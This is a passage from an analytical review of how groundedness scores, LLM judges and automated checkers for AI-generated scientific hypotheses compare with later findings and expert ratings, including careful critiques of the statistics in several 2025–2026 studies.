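A gain of nearly 12 points is useful to a laboratory with more hypotheses than it can test. But more than a quarter of the high-scoring hypotheses were still wrong, so a score above 80 per cent does not mean an 80 per cent chance of being right. Part of the relationship between score and accuracy may also come from how well studied the pairs are. KnowHD will find more papers to support claims about a well-studied gene, and the model will probably make more accurate claims about it too.

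Xiong and colleagues also used the score to choose among hypotheses for the same pair, which removes most of that problem. GPT-4o-mini generated five hypotheses for each pair, and KnowHD selected the one with the highest groundedness score. With both sources, this raised accuracy from 59.93 per cent for a single answer to 63.44 per cent, closing half the gap to the larger GPT-4o in the same setting.

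The method did less well when GPT-4o-mini worked from memory. Choosing by groundedness reached 59.83 per cent, while majority voting, which takes the most common of the five answers, reached 61.86. The difference is about 41 pairs out of 2,024 and could be due to chance. But majority voting needs no search and no checker, so the groundedness score would have to beat it to be worth using.

It isn't clear why outside knowledge made the difference. One possible reason is that a model working from memory fills all five candidates with similar textbook facts, which get similar scores whatever the conclusion. The most common answer at least reflects how sure the model is.

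### Adding papers raised the scores but not the accuracy

The score seems to track accuracy less well when the comparison is between settings instead of between hypotheses. Giving GPT-4o-mini the older papers raised its average groundedness but lowered its accuracy for every type of pair. KnowHD checked the claims against both the graph and the literature in each case.

| Type of pair | Groundedness from memory | Groundedness with literature | Accuracy from memory | Accuracy with literature |
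|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and gene | 74.49 | 83.20 | 61.29 | 59.80 |
| Disease and gene | 78.91 | 85.32 | 59.33 | 53.73 |
| Two genes | 76.16 | 84.48 | 53.02 | 51.19 |

The paper's figures for precision (the share of claimed links that were real) and recall (the share of real links that the model claimed) help explain this. They imply that GPT-4o-mini claimed a link for about 276 of the 674 unrelated pairs when it worked from memory and about 361 when it had the papers. With the papers, it also got the direction right for about 42 more of the 1,350 related pairs, but that didn't make up for the 85 extra false links.

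So the papers seem to have made the model more likely to propose a link, whether or not it was true, and to have given it more material that KnowHD could verify. Someone who compared the two versions by average groundedness would have chosen the less accurate one. The score may be a reasonable way to rank hypotheses from one system, but this result is a strong reason not to use it to rank systems.

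### Did experts prefer the better grounded hypotheses?

TruthHypo's three-way answers are much simpler than most hypotheses, so Xiong and colleagues also ran a small expert study on free-form hypotheses. The topics came from the dataset in *Large Language Models as Biomedical Hypothesis Generators* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which was built from published papers and divided by date. GPT-4o-mini wrote five hypotheses for each topic, with access to the graph and the literature. Xiong and colleagues then paired each topic's highest- and lowest-scoring hypotheses for groundedness and kept the pair if the scores were far enough apart.

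This left 54 pairs. The better grounded hypotheses had an average groundedness of 83.94 per cent, and the others 40.61 per cent. Two domain experts then chose the hypothesis in each pair that they thought more likely to be true. They chose the better grounded one 59.26 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

Xiong and colleagues don't say, in either the paper or the version published in conference proceedings, whether the experts were blind to the scores, so the study can't count as a blinded comparison. If the experts could see the scores, anchoring may have pushed their choices towards the better grounded hypotheses, in which case the true preference would be weaker than 59 per cent.

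The statistics are also weaker than they look. The paper reports a p-value of 0.027, which is the probability of a result at least this strong if the experts had no real preference. That figure can be reproduced by treating the two experts' choices as 108 independent judgements, of which 64 favoured the better grounded hypothesis:

z = (64 − 54) / √(108 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 1.92

A z of 1.92 gives p = 0.027 in a one-sided test, which counts only results in the expected direction. A two-sided test, which also allows for experts preferring the worse-grounded hypothesis, gives about 0.054, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

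The judgements weren't independent either, because both experts read the same 54 pairs and agreed on 80 per cent of them. The 108 judgements therefore contain much less information than 108 independent ones would. Allowing for this lowers z to about 1.52 and raises the two-sided p-value to about 0.13. The 95 per cent confidence interval then runs from roughly 47 to 71 per cent, so the data are compatible with both no preference and quite a strong one.

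GPT-4o judged the same pairs and chose the better grounded hypothesis 61.11 per cent of the time, with a reported p-value of 0.0105. That p-value fits 66 correct choices out of 108, but there were only 54 pairs, so GPT-4o may have judged each pair twice. With 33 correct choices out of 54, even the one-sided p-value would be about 0.051.

The study seems to offer only weak evidence that groundedness is related to perceived truthfulness, although the paper concludes that the relationship is significant. The test also made a preference easier to detect, because it compared the highest- and lowest-scoring hypotheses from each set of five, which differed by 43 points on average. If experts only slightly prefer the higher-scoring hypothesis at that gap, their preference would probably be even weaker between hypotheses that score 75 and 85.

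And since the experts judged truth, the study says little about whether KnowHD measures support correctly.

### BioDisco

*BIODISCO* (Ke, George and colleagues, 2025) used TruthHypo to test a different system, a group of AI agents called BioDisco. The agents search PubMed and a biomedical knowledge graph, write a hypothesis, and revise it up to three times. One agent, the critic, gives each draft an internal score for novelty, relevance, significance and verifiability, and the others use its comments to improve the draft.

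Ke and colleagues had BioDisco write hypotheses about 300 TruthHypo pairs, and a separate agent judged whether each one implied a positive or a negative relation. Accuracy was 90 per cent for chemicals and genes, 82 per cent for diseases and genes, and 83 per cent for two genes. These figures aren't comparable with GPT-4o's much lower ones because Ke and colleagues left out the pairs with no relation. Random guessing would therefore score 50 per cent, and BioDisco could not make the false links that lowered GPT-4o-mini's score.

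The time split was also faulty. BioDisco could search papers up to December 2024, and the answers came from papers published from 2024 onwards, so it may have looked up some of the relations it was supposed to predict. GPT-4.1, the model behind the agents, had training data up to June 2024, which also overlaps with the period the answers came from.

Their other test had a sounder split by date. The 134 hypotheses came from papers published in August 2023, while the literature search stopped at December 2022 and the training data of the model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, ended in 2021. Ke and colleagues gave BioDisco the background to each paper and measured how similar its hypothesis was to the published one, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. The median similarity was 0.68, compared with 0.34 between published hypotheses on different topics.

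That is an easy test to pass, because two texts about the same gene and disease will be more similar than two texts about different ones, whether or not they agree. In one example, the published hypothesis was that the gene PPFIBP1 "may play a role" in resistance to chemotherapy in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. BioDisco wrote, without the "may", that the gene increases resistance to a particular drug by activating a particular signalling pathway. The similarity was 0.65. BioDisco had picked the right gene and the right problem, but the similarity doesn't show whether its extra detail was right.

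Neither test compares the critic's internal scores with the outcomes, so BioDisco's good results don't validate those scores. A worked example in the paper gives some reason to doubt them. The critic raised its score for a hypothesis about blood vessel injury from 17 to 19 out of 20 as the other agents added more proteins to the mechanism, while its verifiability score stayed at 4 out of 5. Ke and colleagues also showed nine experts first and final drafts, and the experts found the final drafts more novel but not necessarily easier to verify.

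### Judges that reward novelty

A judge's score for overall quality may do worse than a groundedness score at identifying ideas that later prove fruitful. In *HindSight*, Jiang (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B write 200 ideas for AI research. Half came from a system that read papers from before June 2023, and half from the same model given only a topic name. A second model, Qwen3-32B, rated all the ideas from 1 to 10.

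Jiang then looked for similar papers among 27,589 that appeared between June 2023 and December 2025. Each matching paper p received an impact score:

h(p) = 0.6 × c(p) + 0.4 × v(p)

Here c(p) is the paper's citation count, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and v(p) is 1 if a top conference accepted the paper and 0 otherwise. An idea received the score of its best match, or zero if it had none.

The judge gave nearly equal average scores for overall quality, 7.44 for the ideas based on papers and 7.40 for those written without them, and rated the ideas written without papers as more novel. Yet 81 per cent of the ideas based on papers matched a later paper, compared with 42 per cent of the others. The ideas based on papers also had a higher average impact score, 0.297 compared with 0.119.

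Among the ideas based on papers, later impact correlated negatively with novelty ratings (rank correlation −0.29) and positively with feasibility ratings (0.25). Among the other ideas, the correlation with novelty was −0.14, which could easily be chance. Jiang's explanation is that the judge rates grand but vague proposals highly. It gave 8 out of 10 to a game-theoretic framework for aligning groups of AI agents, which matched no real paper, and 7.33 to a technical idea about image generation that anticipated one.

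One reason to be cautious about this is that Llama-3.3-70B's training data ran to December 2023, six months past the cut-off. Jiang calls the six months a safety margin, but a safety margin would require the training data to end before June 2023. The leak affected both sets of ideas, so it doesn't obviously explain the gap between them.

The matching method may explain some of the gap between the ideas based on papers and the others, partly because an idea developed from a real paper will tend to read like one. Most similarities between AI papers also fall between 0.91 and 0.98, and the size of the gap depends on the cut-off for a match. At a cut-off of 0.93, the ideas based on papers scored only 1.1 times as high as the others, while at 0.965 they scored 3.8 times as high.

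The name "impact" also overstates what the score measures. The median for the ideas based on papers was 0.403, which is what a paper at a top conference gets if its citations are negligible next to those of the most cited paper in the pool. For many ideas, the score may measure little more than whether they resemble a conference paper.

Yang and Shi (2026), in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, avoid these problems by using questions whose answers are already in a table. Their hypotheses are about neural network design, for example that a certain change helps more when another part of the network takes a particular form. Other researchers had already trained every network in the set, so Yang and Shi could check each claim exactly. Only 11 to 14 per cent of the possible claims were true.

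They then had a program revise the instructions and steps a model used to write its hypotheses, with an LLM judge's ratings for novelty and quality as the reward. The ratings rose, but the share of claims that were true fell by 46 to 68 per cent across all three hypothesis-writing models and both sets of questions. These results came from a single run of the program, so the size of the fall may not be typical, but they show that a judge's ratings can rise while the share of true claims falls sharply.

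Selection worked better in another part of their study. When Claude Sonnet drafted 30 claims and kept 10 in a separate step, 83 per cent of the claims were true, compared with 79 per cent when it wrote ten directly. It was instructed to keep claims that it believed but other models would doubt. However, when Yang and Shi separately asked Sonnet how likely each claim was, it rated 45 per cent of the rejected claims as likely and only 27 per cent of the ones it kept, so the improvement apparently did not come from following that instruction.

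### Scoring a hypothesis by how probable its words are

Another approach skips the judge's opinion and uses the probabilities that a language model calculates for each word. Rajwal, Das and Ghosal (2026), in *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?*, tested this on 1,323 papers from 12 disciplines. For each paper, a model received the background, the research question and one of 16 hypotheses, of which only one was the paper's own. The main score is the average surprise per token:

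S(h) = −(1/n) × Σ log P(token t | background, question and earlier tokens)

Here n is the number of tokens in the hypothesis, and a lower S means the model assigns the text a higher probability. The other score uses the model's raw output for each token, before it is converted to a probability. Rajwal and colleagues call both energy scores.

The paper's own hypothesis came first 33.0 per cent of the time, averaged over seven small and medium-sized models and both scores, compared with 6.25 per cent expected by chance. GPT-5, given all 16 hypotheses in one prompt and asked to name the best five, put the right one first 16.6 per cent of the time. The best result was 53.1 per cent, from a Llama model with only a billion parameters, but Rajwal and colleagues picked it from 14 combinations of model and score after seeing the results and warn against taking it at face value.

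They also report that the right hypothesis beat a rival in only 37.4 per cent of GPT-5's head-to-head comparisons, which they describe as below random. The result looks worse than random because the scoring rule placed the right hypothesis last of all 16 whenever it was missing from GPT-5's top five. Random guessing would get about 27 per cent under this rule, so GPT-5 did better than chance.

Even so, these scores measure how expected the text is. They aren't groundedness scores, because no step compares the hypothesis with a source. Rajwal and colleagues acknowledge that the real hypotheses, which experts wrote, may simply read better than the false ones. The raw scores also varied a great deal between models. All seven models ranked the right hypothesis first for 167 papers when the score used probabilities, but for only three when it used the raw outputs. If the score reflected a common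 sign of scientific merit, the models should have agreed more often.

A hypothesis can also be probable because it is conventional. "The drug slows kidney scarring" may be a more probable sentence than "the drug speeds up kidney scarring" simply because papers usually report that drugs help. Rajwal and colleagues plan to compare the scores with expert rankings of unpublished hypotheses, which would be a much better test.

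### Later publication is an imperfect stand-in for truth

A time-split test checks predictions made from earlier literature against later literature, which doesn't cover every prediction. Rangelov (2026), in *A Multi-Agent Pipeline for Autonomous Hypothesis Generation*, tested 60 predictions that a system had made from literature before 2015, and found that later independent work had confirmed 18 per cent. The other 82 per cent weren't necessarily wrong, because researchers may not have tested some of them.

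TruthHypo has the same weakness in its 674 pairs with no relation. The label means that the graph contains no link between the two entities, not that anyone looked for one and found nothing. Some of the GPT-4o-mini links counted as false could therefore be real but undiscovered, and a checker would look worse for giving them high scores.

The positive answers are more reliable, because more than one paper had to report each relation. But journals publish positive findings more readily than negative ones, several papers can share a mistake, and the software that builds the graph can misread papers. Ke and colleagues object more broadly that a hypothesis can be valuable even if it later proves false. Jiang concedes that *HindSight* may undervalue ideas that open new directions, since they resemble nothing published in the following 30 months.

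A well-grounded hypothesis can be false, so even a perfect answer key doesn't directly measure groundedness. If the gout drug failed its trial in 2024, a time-split test would count a high score as an error, even if the score accurately reflected the evidence available in 2022.

In *Medical Causal Hypothesis Verification with Large Language Models* (2026), models judged whether medical causal claims were true and cited papers in support. The share of cited papers that were valid ranged from 11 per cent for the worst model to 58 per cent for the best. A model can therefore reach the right verdict but cite a paper that doesn't exist, and it would still get full credit on a test that marks only the verdict.

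## Studies in which experts and machines rate the same claims

Researchers can test a groundedness score more directly than with a time-split by giving experts and the scorer the same claims, evidence and scale, and measuring how closely their ratings match. In the gout-drug example, the checker and two kidney specialists would each rate the hypothesis from 1 to 5, then rate as many other claims as resources allowed.

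Specialists disagree with each other too, so the usual benchmark for the checker is the agreement between experts. Many studies, however, compare the checker with the average of two experts, and an average is less noisy than either expert alone. If two experts' ratings correlate at r, and their errors are independent and equally large, a third expert of the same quality should correlate with their average at

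r × √(2 / (1 + r))

When r is 0.80, this comes to 0.84, so a checker that correlates with the average at 0.80 is slightly worse than an expert.

### SKiM-GPT: fourteen hypotheses about drugs

*SKiM-GPT* (Freeman, Millikin and colleagues, 2025) tested a program that scores hypotheses of the form "drug X treats disease Y through its effect on gene Z". The program searches PubMed abstracts for drugs, genes and diseases that appear together more often than expected by chance. An LLM then reads the abstracts for one combination and scores the hypothesis from −2 (the abstracts strongly refute it) to +2 (they strongly support it). This scale can separate contradicted claims from unstudied ones, both of which KnowHD scores as zero.

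The test covered 14 hypotheses, each made by filling in the template with a combination from the search. Two of the paper's authors picked the combinations to cover the whole scale, and deliberately included two spurious ones. Four computational biologists then scored the hypotheses from the abstracts, as the program did. All four were authors of the paper, including the two who had picked the combinations. Those two didn't tell their co-authors why they had picked each combination until the scoring was over. Freeman and colleagues don't say whether the biologists could see the program's scores, so the comparison was at best partly blinded.

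The program scored each hypothesis ten times. Its agreement with the biologists was 0.84 on quadratic-weighted kappa, a version of kappa that penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. Mistaking +2 for −2 costs 16 times as much as mistaking +2 for +1:

κ = 1 − (average squared difference between raters) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

A kappa of 0.84 is high, but the same errors give a higher kappa when the scores are more widely spread. The program's typical error (the root mean square) was 0.57 points, which squares to about 0.325. Suppose that the program's scores and the biologists' scores have the same average and a standard deviation of 1. Chance would then produce an average squared difference of 2, and kappa would be 1 − 0.325/2, or 0.84. With a standard deviation of 0.5, chance would produce an average squared difference of 0.5, and kappa would be only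 0.35. A laboratory whose hypotheses mostly deserve a 0 or a +1 should therefore expect a lower kappa than Freeman and colleagues found, even if the program's errors are no larger.

The program's median score had the same direction as the biologists' median for 13 of the 14 hypotheses. It fell within the range of the biologists' four scores for 12, but this test is lenient because the range widens as the biologists disagree more. The main results include no kappa between the biologists themselves, so it's hard to say whether another biologist would have scored higher or lower than 0.84.

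Freeman and colleagues also tested a filter, a small language model that discards irrelevant abstracts before anyone scores the hypothesis. One problem it addresses is that "AHR" can mean either a gene (the aryl hydrocarbon receptor) or a statistic (the adjusted hazard ratio). On 72 test abstracts, the filter kept 46 of the 48 relevant ones and discarded 16 of the 24 irrelevant ones.

However, filtering hardly changed the agreement with the biologists. Kappa stayed at 0.84, the typical error rose from 0.57 to 0.64, and the direction matched for all 14 hypotheses instead of 13. The irrelevant abstracts may have had little effect on the LLM's ratings even before filtering, or 14 hypotheses may be too few to show a benefit. Most of the filter's training and test examples came from the literature on these same 14 hypotheses, so the filter may do worse on new ones.

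Filtering can also leave the program with nothing to score. In a separate check of 20 combinations for breast cancer, it returned no score for the gene SLN because "SLN" often means "sentinel lymph node" in cancer papers.

The LLM and the biologists might agree on famous drugs simply because the answers are already well known. Freeman and colleagues tested this with 20 approved breast cancer drugs. Without any abstracts, the LLM gave a median score of +2 to the claim that each drug improves patients' outcomes, so it had clearly learned about them in training. But when it received fake abstracts reporting that the drugs didn't work, it gave a median of +2 to the negative version of the claim. This is good evidence that the score depends on the text provided, which also means that a bad paper would influence it just as readily.

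### StatefulDiscovery: claims from data analysis

Chen, Liu and Yang (2026) ran a larger test in *STATEFUL DISCOVERY* and did report how well the experts agreed. They studied AI agents that receive a dataset without a question and have to find something worth claiming. With data on dyslexia, for example, an agent might report that dyslexic readers read more slowly, which the measurements show directly. It might also claim that a non-native language background makes the difficulty worse, which would go beyond the evidence if the groups had done different tasks.

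Five AI systems wrote the claims. An LLM judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored each claim from 1 to 5 for evidential support, meaning how well the output of the system's own code supports it. The judge separately scored discovery value, meaning how much the claim adds to a simple first analysis. For each measure, Chen and colleagues drew 120 claims, balanced across the five systems and spread over the judge's scores. Two PhD-level annotators, one with a background in statistics and the other in biology, scored them independently. Both were colleagues of the authors but not authors. The annotation form showed the dataset, the claim and the evidence, but not the judge's score or the system's name. The paper doesn't explicitly describe the rating as blinded.

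| Measure | Comparison | Rank correlation | Average error | Within one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential support | Expert with expert | 0.809 | 0.389 | 96.6% |
| Evidential support | Judge with experts' average | 0.687 | 0.627 | 86.4% |
| Discovery value | Expert with expert | 0.860 | 0.233 | 98.3% |
| Discovery value | Judge with experts' average | 0.782 | 0.617 | 91.7% |

The judge did worse than an expert on both measures, and the gap is larger than it appears in the table. By the formula above, a third expert's ratings for evidential support should correlate with the average of the other two at about 0.85, compared with 0.687 for the judge's. That is still useful for ranking claims, but the judge's rating differed from the experts' average by more than one point on about one claim in seven.

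Differences in the instructions may explain part of the gap. Annotators had instructions to mark down claims that turn an association into a cause, generalise beyond what was tested or ignore negative results. The judge had a more general prompt to assess whether the inference was sound and whether the claim overstated the data. For discovery value, the two sets of instructions were nearly identical, and the judge's rank correlation was closer to the experts'. Giving the judge the annotators' full instructions would be an easy way to test this explanation.

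The average error of 0.627 also doesn't show whether the judge scores claims too high, too low or erratically, and Chen and colleagues don't report which. The direction matters because they count a claim as high-quality only if it scores at least 4 on both measures. 24.5 per cent of StatefulDiscovery's claims met that standard, compared with 20.8 per cent for its closest rival, SAGA. If the judge scores StatefulDiscovery's style of claim higher than it should, relative to SAGA's, correcting for that could easily erase the gap of 3.7 percentage points.

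As with VeriGraph, claims could be well supported without being useful. OpenEvolve, one of the five systems, had the highest average score for evidential support (4.78) and the lowest for discovery value (1.44). About a fifth of its claims only reported which data were available or what format the files were in.

### RIGOURATE: overstatement in published research

The two studies above examined how well the evidence supports a claim. In *RIGOURATE*, James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) examined whether a claim is worded more strongly than its evidence supports, which is close to evidence proportionality. They used 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of 872 machine-learning papers. Human researchers submitted these papers to two leading conferences, so the claims are not AI-generated hypotheses.

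A panel of eight LLMs gathered the passages, tables and figures relevant to each claim and scored the claim from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated). They scored each claim once from the paper alone and again with each peer reviewer's comments in the prompt.

To validate the scores, James and colleagues had two PhD-level evaluators in computer science each rate 30 claims on a five-point scale, with the evidence in front of them. The team chose claims that covered the full range of scores and converted the machine scores to the same five-point scale. Agreement was 0.62 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa that allows more than two raters. James and colleagues call this "substantial", but it is slightly below 0.667, the lowest value at which Krippendorff recommended drawing even tentative conclusions.

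The 0.62 is also hard to interpret because James and colleagues don't separately report agreement between the two evaluators or say whether the evaluators could see the machine scores. If the alpha covers all three sets of ratings, it partly reflects agreement between the two humans. Because peer reviewers' comments helped shape the machine scores, the result doesn't show how well LLMs detect overstatement without expert help.

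With the comments, 73 per cent of the scores below 0.3 rose and 79 per cent of those above 0.7 fell. James and colleagues suggest that the comments improved the scores' calibration. They may be right, but a second noisy rating alone would produce the same pattern, because a very high or very low first score is partly due to chance.

A reader with a new paper would use a smaller model that James and colleagues trained to imitate the panel. This model's scores correlated with the panel's at 0.65, but James and colleagues did not compare them with human ratings. The panel's correlation of 0.62 with human ratings therefore validates the smaller model's training data, but validates the model itself only indirectly.

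In a small but encouraging demonstration, James and colleagues took a paper on how language models represent sentences, of which Xiao was an author, and scored four versions of a claim against the same evidence. A version that began "We formally prove" scored 0.85, because the paper contained experiments and no proof, while one that began "Our observations suggest" scored 0.1. VeriGraph's grounding rate, which ignores hedges, would probably miss much of this difference. But the four versions differed in content as well as confidence, so the demonstration doesn't isolate the effect of hedging.

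### Two checkers with the same average

Studies often report a single average, such as the share of a system's claims that pass a check. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026) shows how much this can leave out. A small language model on a laptop wrote cited briefs on 63 research questions under eight settings, producing 9,226 claims with citations. Two automated checkers, HHEM-2.1-Open and a general entailment model based on DeBERTa, then judged whether the cited source supported each claim, but no human rated the claims.

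DeBERTa passed 51.2 per cent of the claims and HHEM passed 52.1 per cent, which makes them look interchangeable. Yet they gave different verdicts on 25.1 per cent of the claims, and their kappa was only 0.50. The published figures are enough to work out the full table, in percentages of all claims:

| | HHEM passes | HHEM rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa passes | 39.1 | 12.1 | 51.2 |
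| DeBERTa rejects | 13.0 | 35.8 | 48.8 |
| Total | 52.1 | 47.9 | 100 |

DeBERTa and HHEM have nearly the same pass rate because their disagreements almost cancel out. About 1,100 claims passed only DeBERTa, and about 1,200 passed only HHEM. Two checkers with these pass rates could disagree on as few as 1 per cent of the claims or as many as 97 per cent, so readers can infer almost nothing about agreement from the pass rates alone.

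If each claim is either supported or not, one of the two checkers is wrong whenever they disagree. Their error rates therefore total at least 25.1 per cent, so at least one of them is wrong about an eighth of the claims or more. Both could also be wrong about claims on which they agree. The similar pass rates show only that neither checker is more lenient than the other overall. Chaganti takes them to mean that there is no systematic bias, but both checkers could be far more lenient than an expert, and Chaganti acknowledges that nobody has compared them with human readers on these papers.

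The choice of checker affected one of the paper's main findings. Chaganti compared briefs based on the right papers with briefs based on whatever a search found. When the model could read 1,500 characters of each source, the difference in pass rates was 0.1 percentage points with DeBERTa and 3.8 with HHEM. Other findings depended less on the checker. Both checkers gave higher pass rates when the model could read more of each source.

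Pass rates also depend on the checker's threshold. DeBERTa returns a probability, and Chaganti counted a claim as supported at 0.5 or above. In one of the eight settings, raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 cut the pass rate from 58 to 35 per cent.

Sometimes even the average scores from different entailment models are far apart. Deka and Singh (2026), in *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts*, had LLMs write evidence for and against health claims, and used four entailment models to check it against trusted reference evidence. The share that passed was 8, 25, 52 or 67 per cent, depending on the entailment model.

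### Does fixed evidence explain the good results?

In the tests of SKiM-GPT and StatefulDiscovery, the experts and the LLM read the same evidence and answered one narrow question, which probably explains part of their agreement. Because the evidence was fixed, the LLM couldn't get an answer wrong because a search missed a paper, as KnowHD can. The results therefore validate the LLM's reading of evidence, but not the whole system's ability to find it. A scorer that has to find its own evidence could agree with experts much less.

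Other studies give some support to the idea that narrow questions help. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compared LLM judges with five experts on three specific scores, one of which assessed validity with a list of separate checks. Kappa between the judges and the experts' combined labels ranged from 0.77 to 0.84, each value within the range of agreement between pairs of experts.

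Experts and LLMs have agreed less on broader questions. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three experts assessed each of 100 samples and chose which of two outputs they preferred overall. The best LLM judge matched the majority choice 75.3 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.44. *HypER* (2025) compared an LLM's and experts' ratings of 15 generated hypotheses and found rank correlations of 0.57 for clarity and −0.08 for feasibility. Judging feasibility, unlike clarity, requires knowing what a laboratory can do.

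Experts also agree less with each other when the question is broad, so a judge can match their level of agreement without being very reliable. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas on six qualities without knowing which system had produced them. Their scores correlated with each other at 0.57 on average, and GPT-6 Astra's correlated with theirs at 0.59. Relative to how well the experts agreed, GPT-6 Astra did better than Gemini did in the study by Chen and colleagues, even though its correlation was lower. The exception was soundness, which is probably the closest of the six qualities to groundedness. On soundness, GPT-6 Astra agreed with the experts less than they agreed with each other.

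But raters can still disagree when the evidence is fixed and the question is narrow. Deka and Singh had two master's students in biotechnology rate 100 pieces of AI-written evidence, after reading a one-page rubric and practising on five items. Each student saw the claim, the reference evidence and the AI system's output, but not which model had written it or what the correct verdict was. They weren't allowed to search for other information. The kappa between the two students for whether the evidence was supported was only 0.39. Kappa between a student and either of two LLM judges ranged from 0.24 to 0.30.

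Several factors may explain Deka and Singh's low result. They deliberately included many difficult items. Their raters were students, while Freeman and colleagues used experienced biologists who had worked on the same project and probably shared a standard. Deka and Singh also used ordinary kappa with five categories, which counts "supported" and "partially supported" as a complete disagreement. Weighted kappa would have given partial credit, so the gap between 0.84 and 0.39 overstates the difference between the studies.

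Verdicts can depend heavily on whether partial support counts. In *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), LLMs answered clinical questions and backed each claim with exact quotes from medical guidelines. According to an LLM judge, the quotes at least partly supported 97.7 per cent of the claims by Claude Opus 5, but fully supported only 37.1 per cent. If an expert passed only fully supported claims and a checker also passed partly supported ones, they could interpret every quote the same way and still give different verdicts on about 60 per cent of the claims. Defining "supported" before the rating starts would prevent this, but giving both raters the same evidence would not.

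### Small samples and selected items

These studies are small because expert review is slow. The biologists in the SKiM-GPT study took an average of 8.4 hours each to read 159 abstracts, while the program took 14 minutes.

None of the three main studies gives a confidence interval for its agreement with experts, so the intervals here are rough calculations. SKiM-GPT matched the biologists' direction on all 14 hypotheses, which is compatible with a true agreement rate as low as 77 per cent. For evidential support in StatefulDiscovery, the judge's correlation of 0.687 has an interval of about 0.57 to 0.78, and the experts' correlation of 0.809 has an interval of about 0.73 to 0.87. These calculations treat the items as a random sample of independent cases, which they weren't, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

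In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), five participants compared the same 10 pairs of AI-written research reports without knowing which method had produced which report. An LLM judge agreed with an individual participant 68 per cent of the time, while two participants agreed with each other 58 per cent of the time. The paper suggests that the judge may track the expert consensus better than a typical individual does. However, the reported interval for the 68 per cent figure is 54 to 80, so the judge could also agree with participants slightly less often than they agree with each other.

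The choice of items also affects the results. Chen and colleagues spread their sample over the judge's scores, and James and colleagues did much the same. This is sensible because a random sample might contain very few badly supported claims, but it also tends to raise the correlation, for the same reason that a wide spread raises weighted kappa. The judge would probably rank claims less reliably in ordinary use, where most may score 4 or 5. Deka and Singh's difficult items would tend to lower measured agreement. Neither kind of sample shows how often a checker would agree with an expert on a system's next hypothesis.

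With only two or three experts, the result can also depend on who they are. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) is among the most clearly blinded studies here. Its experts rated 60 records of AI agents planning experiments without seeing which model had written each one or the LLM judges' scores and reasons. For how well the agents designed experiments to tell rival hypotheses apart, one expert's average scores for each model correlated with the LLM judge's at 0.82, and the other expert's at 0.58. The researchers had set a threshold of 0.70 in advance, so the judge would have passed if they had recruited only the first expert and failed if they had recruited only the second.

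Agreement between experts can vary greatly with how researchers measure it. In *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal*, three experts answered multiple-choice questions about 24 cancer papers. At least two of them gave the same answer 92 per cent of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.34. The researchers concluded that alpha didn't reflect the broader pattern and designed their own measures. However, two out of three people can easily agree by chance. If all three guessed at random, at least two would give the same answer 78 per cent of the time on a question with three options, and every time on a yes-or-no question.

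## Experiments that change the evidence

A checker can agree with an expert without using the evidence. An LLM trained on the mouse study may pass the claim that mice bred without enzyme E develop less scar tissue in the lung, whatever papers are in its prompt. Changing the evidence can detect this when comparing ratings of the same items can't, because a score for support should fall when the support is removed. In the gout-drug example, four of the five claims had support, for a score of 0.8. Removing the mouse study from everything the checker could read should lower the score to 0.6.

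Researchers can keep the hypothesis fixed and change the evidence given to the checker, which tests the checker alone. They can also change the evidence given to the generating model and score the new hypothesis it writes. In this second design, the score drops only if the model writes a hypothesis with weaker support and the checker detects the difference. The two main studies of hypotheses, HypoKG and HypER, used the second design.

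The size of the drop should also reflect the degree of error. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) lists this first among the five conditions of GO FIGURE, an earlier set of requirements for measures of factual accuracy. ROUGE, an older measure of shared words, sometimes gave higher scores to more corrupted summaries.

### Checkers that keep their verdict without the evidence

Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, kept each claim fixed and deleted its evidence. An LLM received a claim and a list of sentences, decided whether the sentences supported or refuted the claim, and cited the ones it had relied on. The researchers then deleted the cited sentences and asked again, repeating this up to four times. An LLM that relied on the evidence should switch to "not enough information" once the evidence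 is gone.

On SciFact, a set of scientific claims paired with research abstracts, GPT-4o-mini gave the correct verdict for 83 per cent of the claims. After the first deletion it still gave the original correct verdict for 31 per cent. Some of these verdicts may have been justified, because an abstract can support a claim in more than one sentence. After four deletions almost none of the correct verdicts remained. On the Wikipedia claims in FEVER, however, GPT-4o-mini kept more than a fifth of its original accuracy after four deletions, probably because it had learned many of those facts in training. This suggests that a checker may pass the textbook background in a hypothesis with or without evidence, but can rely less on its training when it checks a new causal link.

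Ordinary accuracy tests can fail to show whether a model depends on the evidence it is given. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on claims with complete evidence, which raised its accuracy on SciFact from 83 to 90 per cent. The model kept 90 per cent of that accuracy after the first deletion of evidence, because its training had never rewarded it for answering that information was missing. When they added training examples with the evidence removed, the model reached 89 per cent accuracy but kept only 8 per cent of it after the first deletion, so only this version depended on the evidence.

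In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the evidence instead of removing it. They asked LLM judges to mark answers against a reference answer, then swapped in a wrong reference to see whether the judges still followed it. On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5 to 49.8 per cent when the new reference was a random answer of the same type, about what it would get by rejecting every answer. With a plausible wrong reference, it fell to 77.1 per cent. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6 to 95.3 per cent with the random swap. GPT-4o was the main judge in HypoKG, so its tendency to override the reference is a concern there, although it probably had less memorised knowledge to use instead for little-studied pairs of enzymes and diseases.

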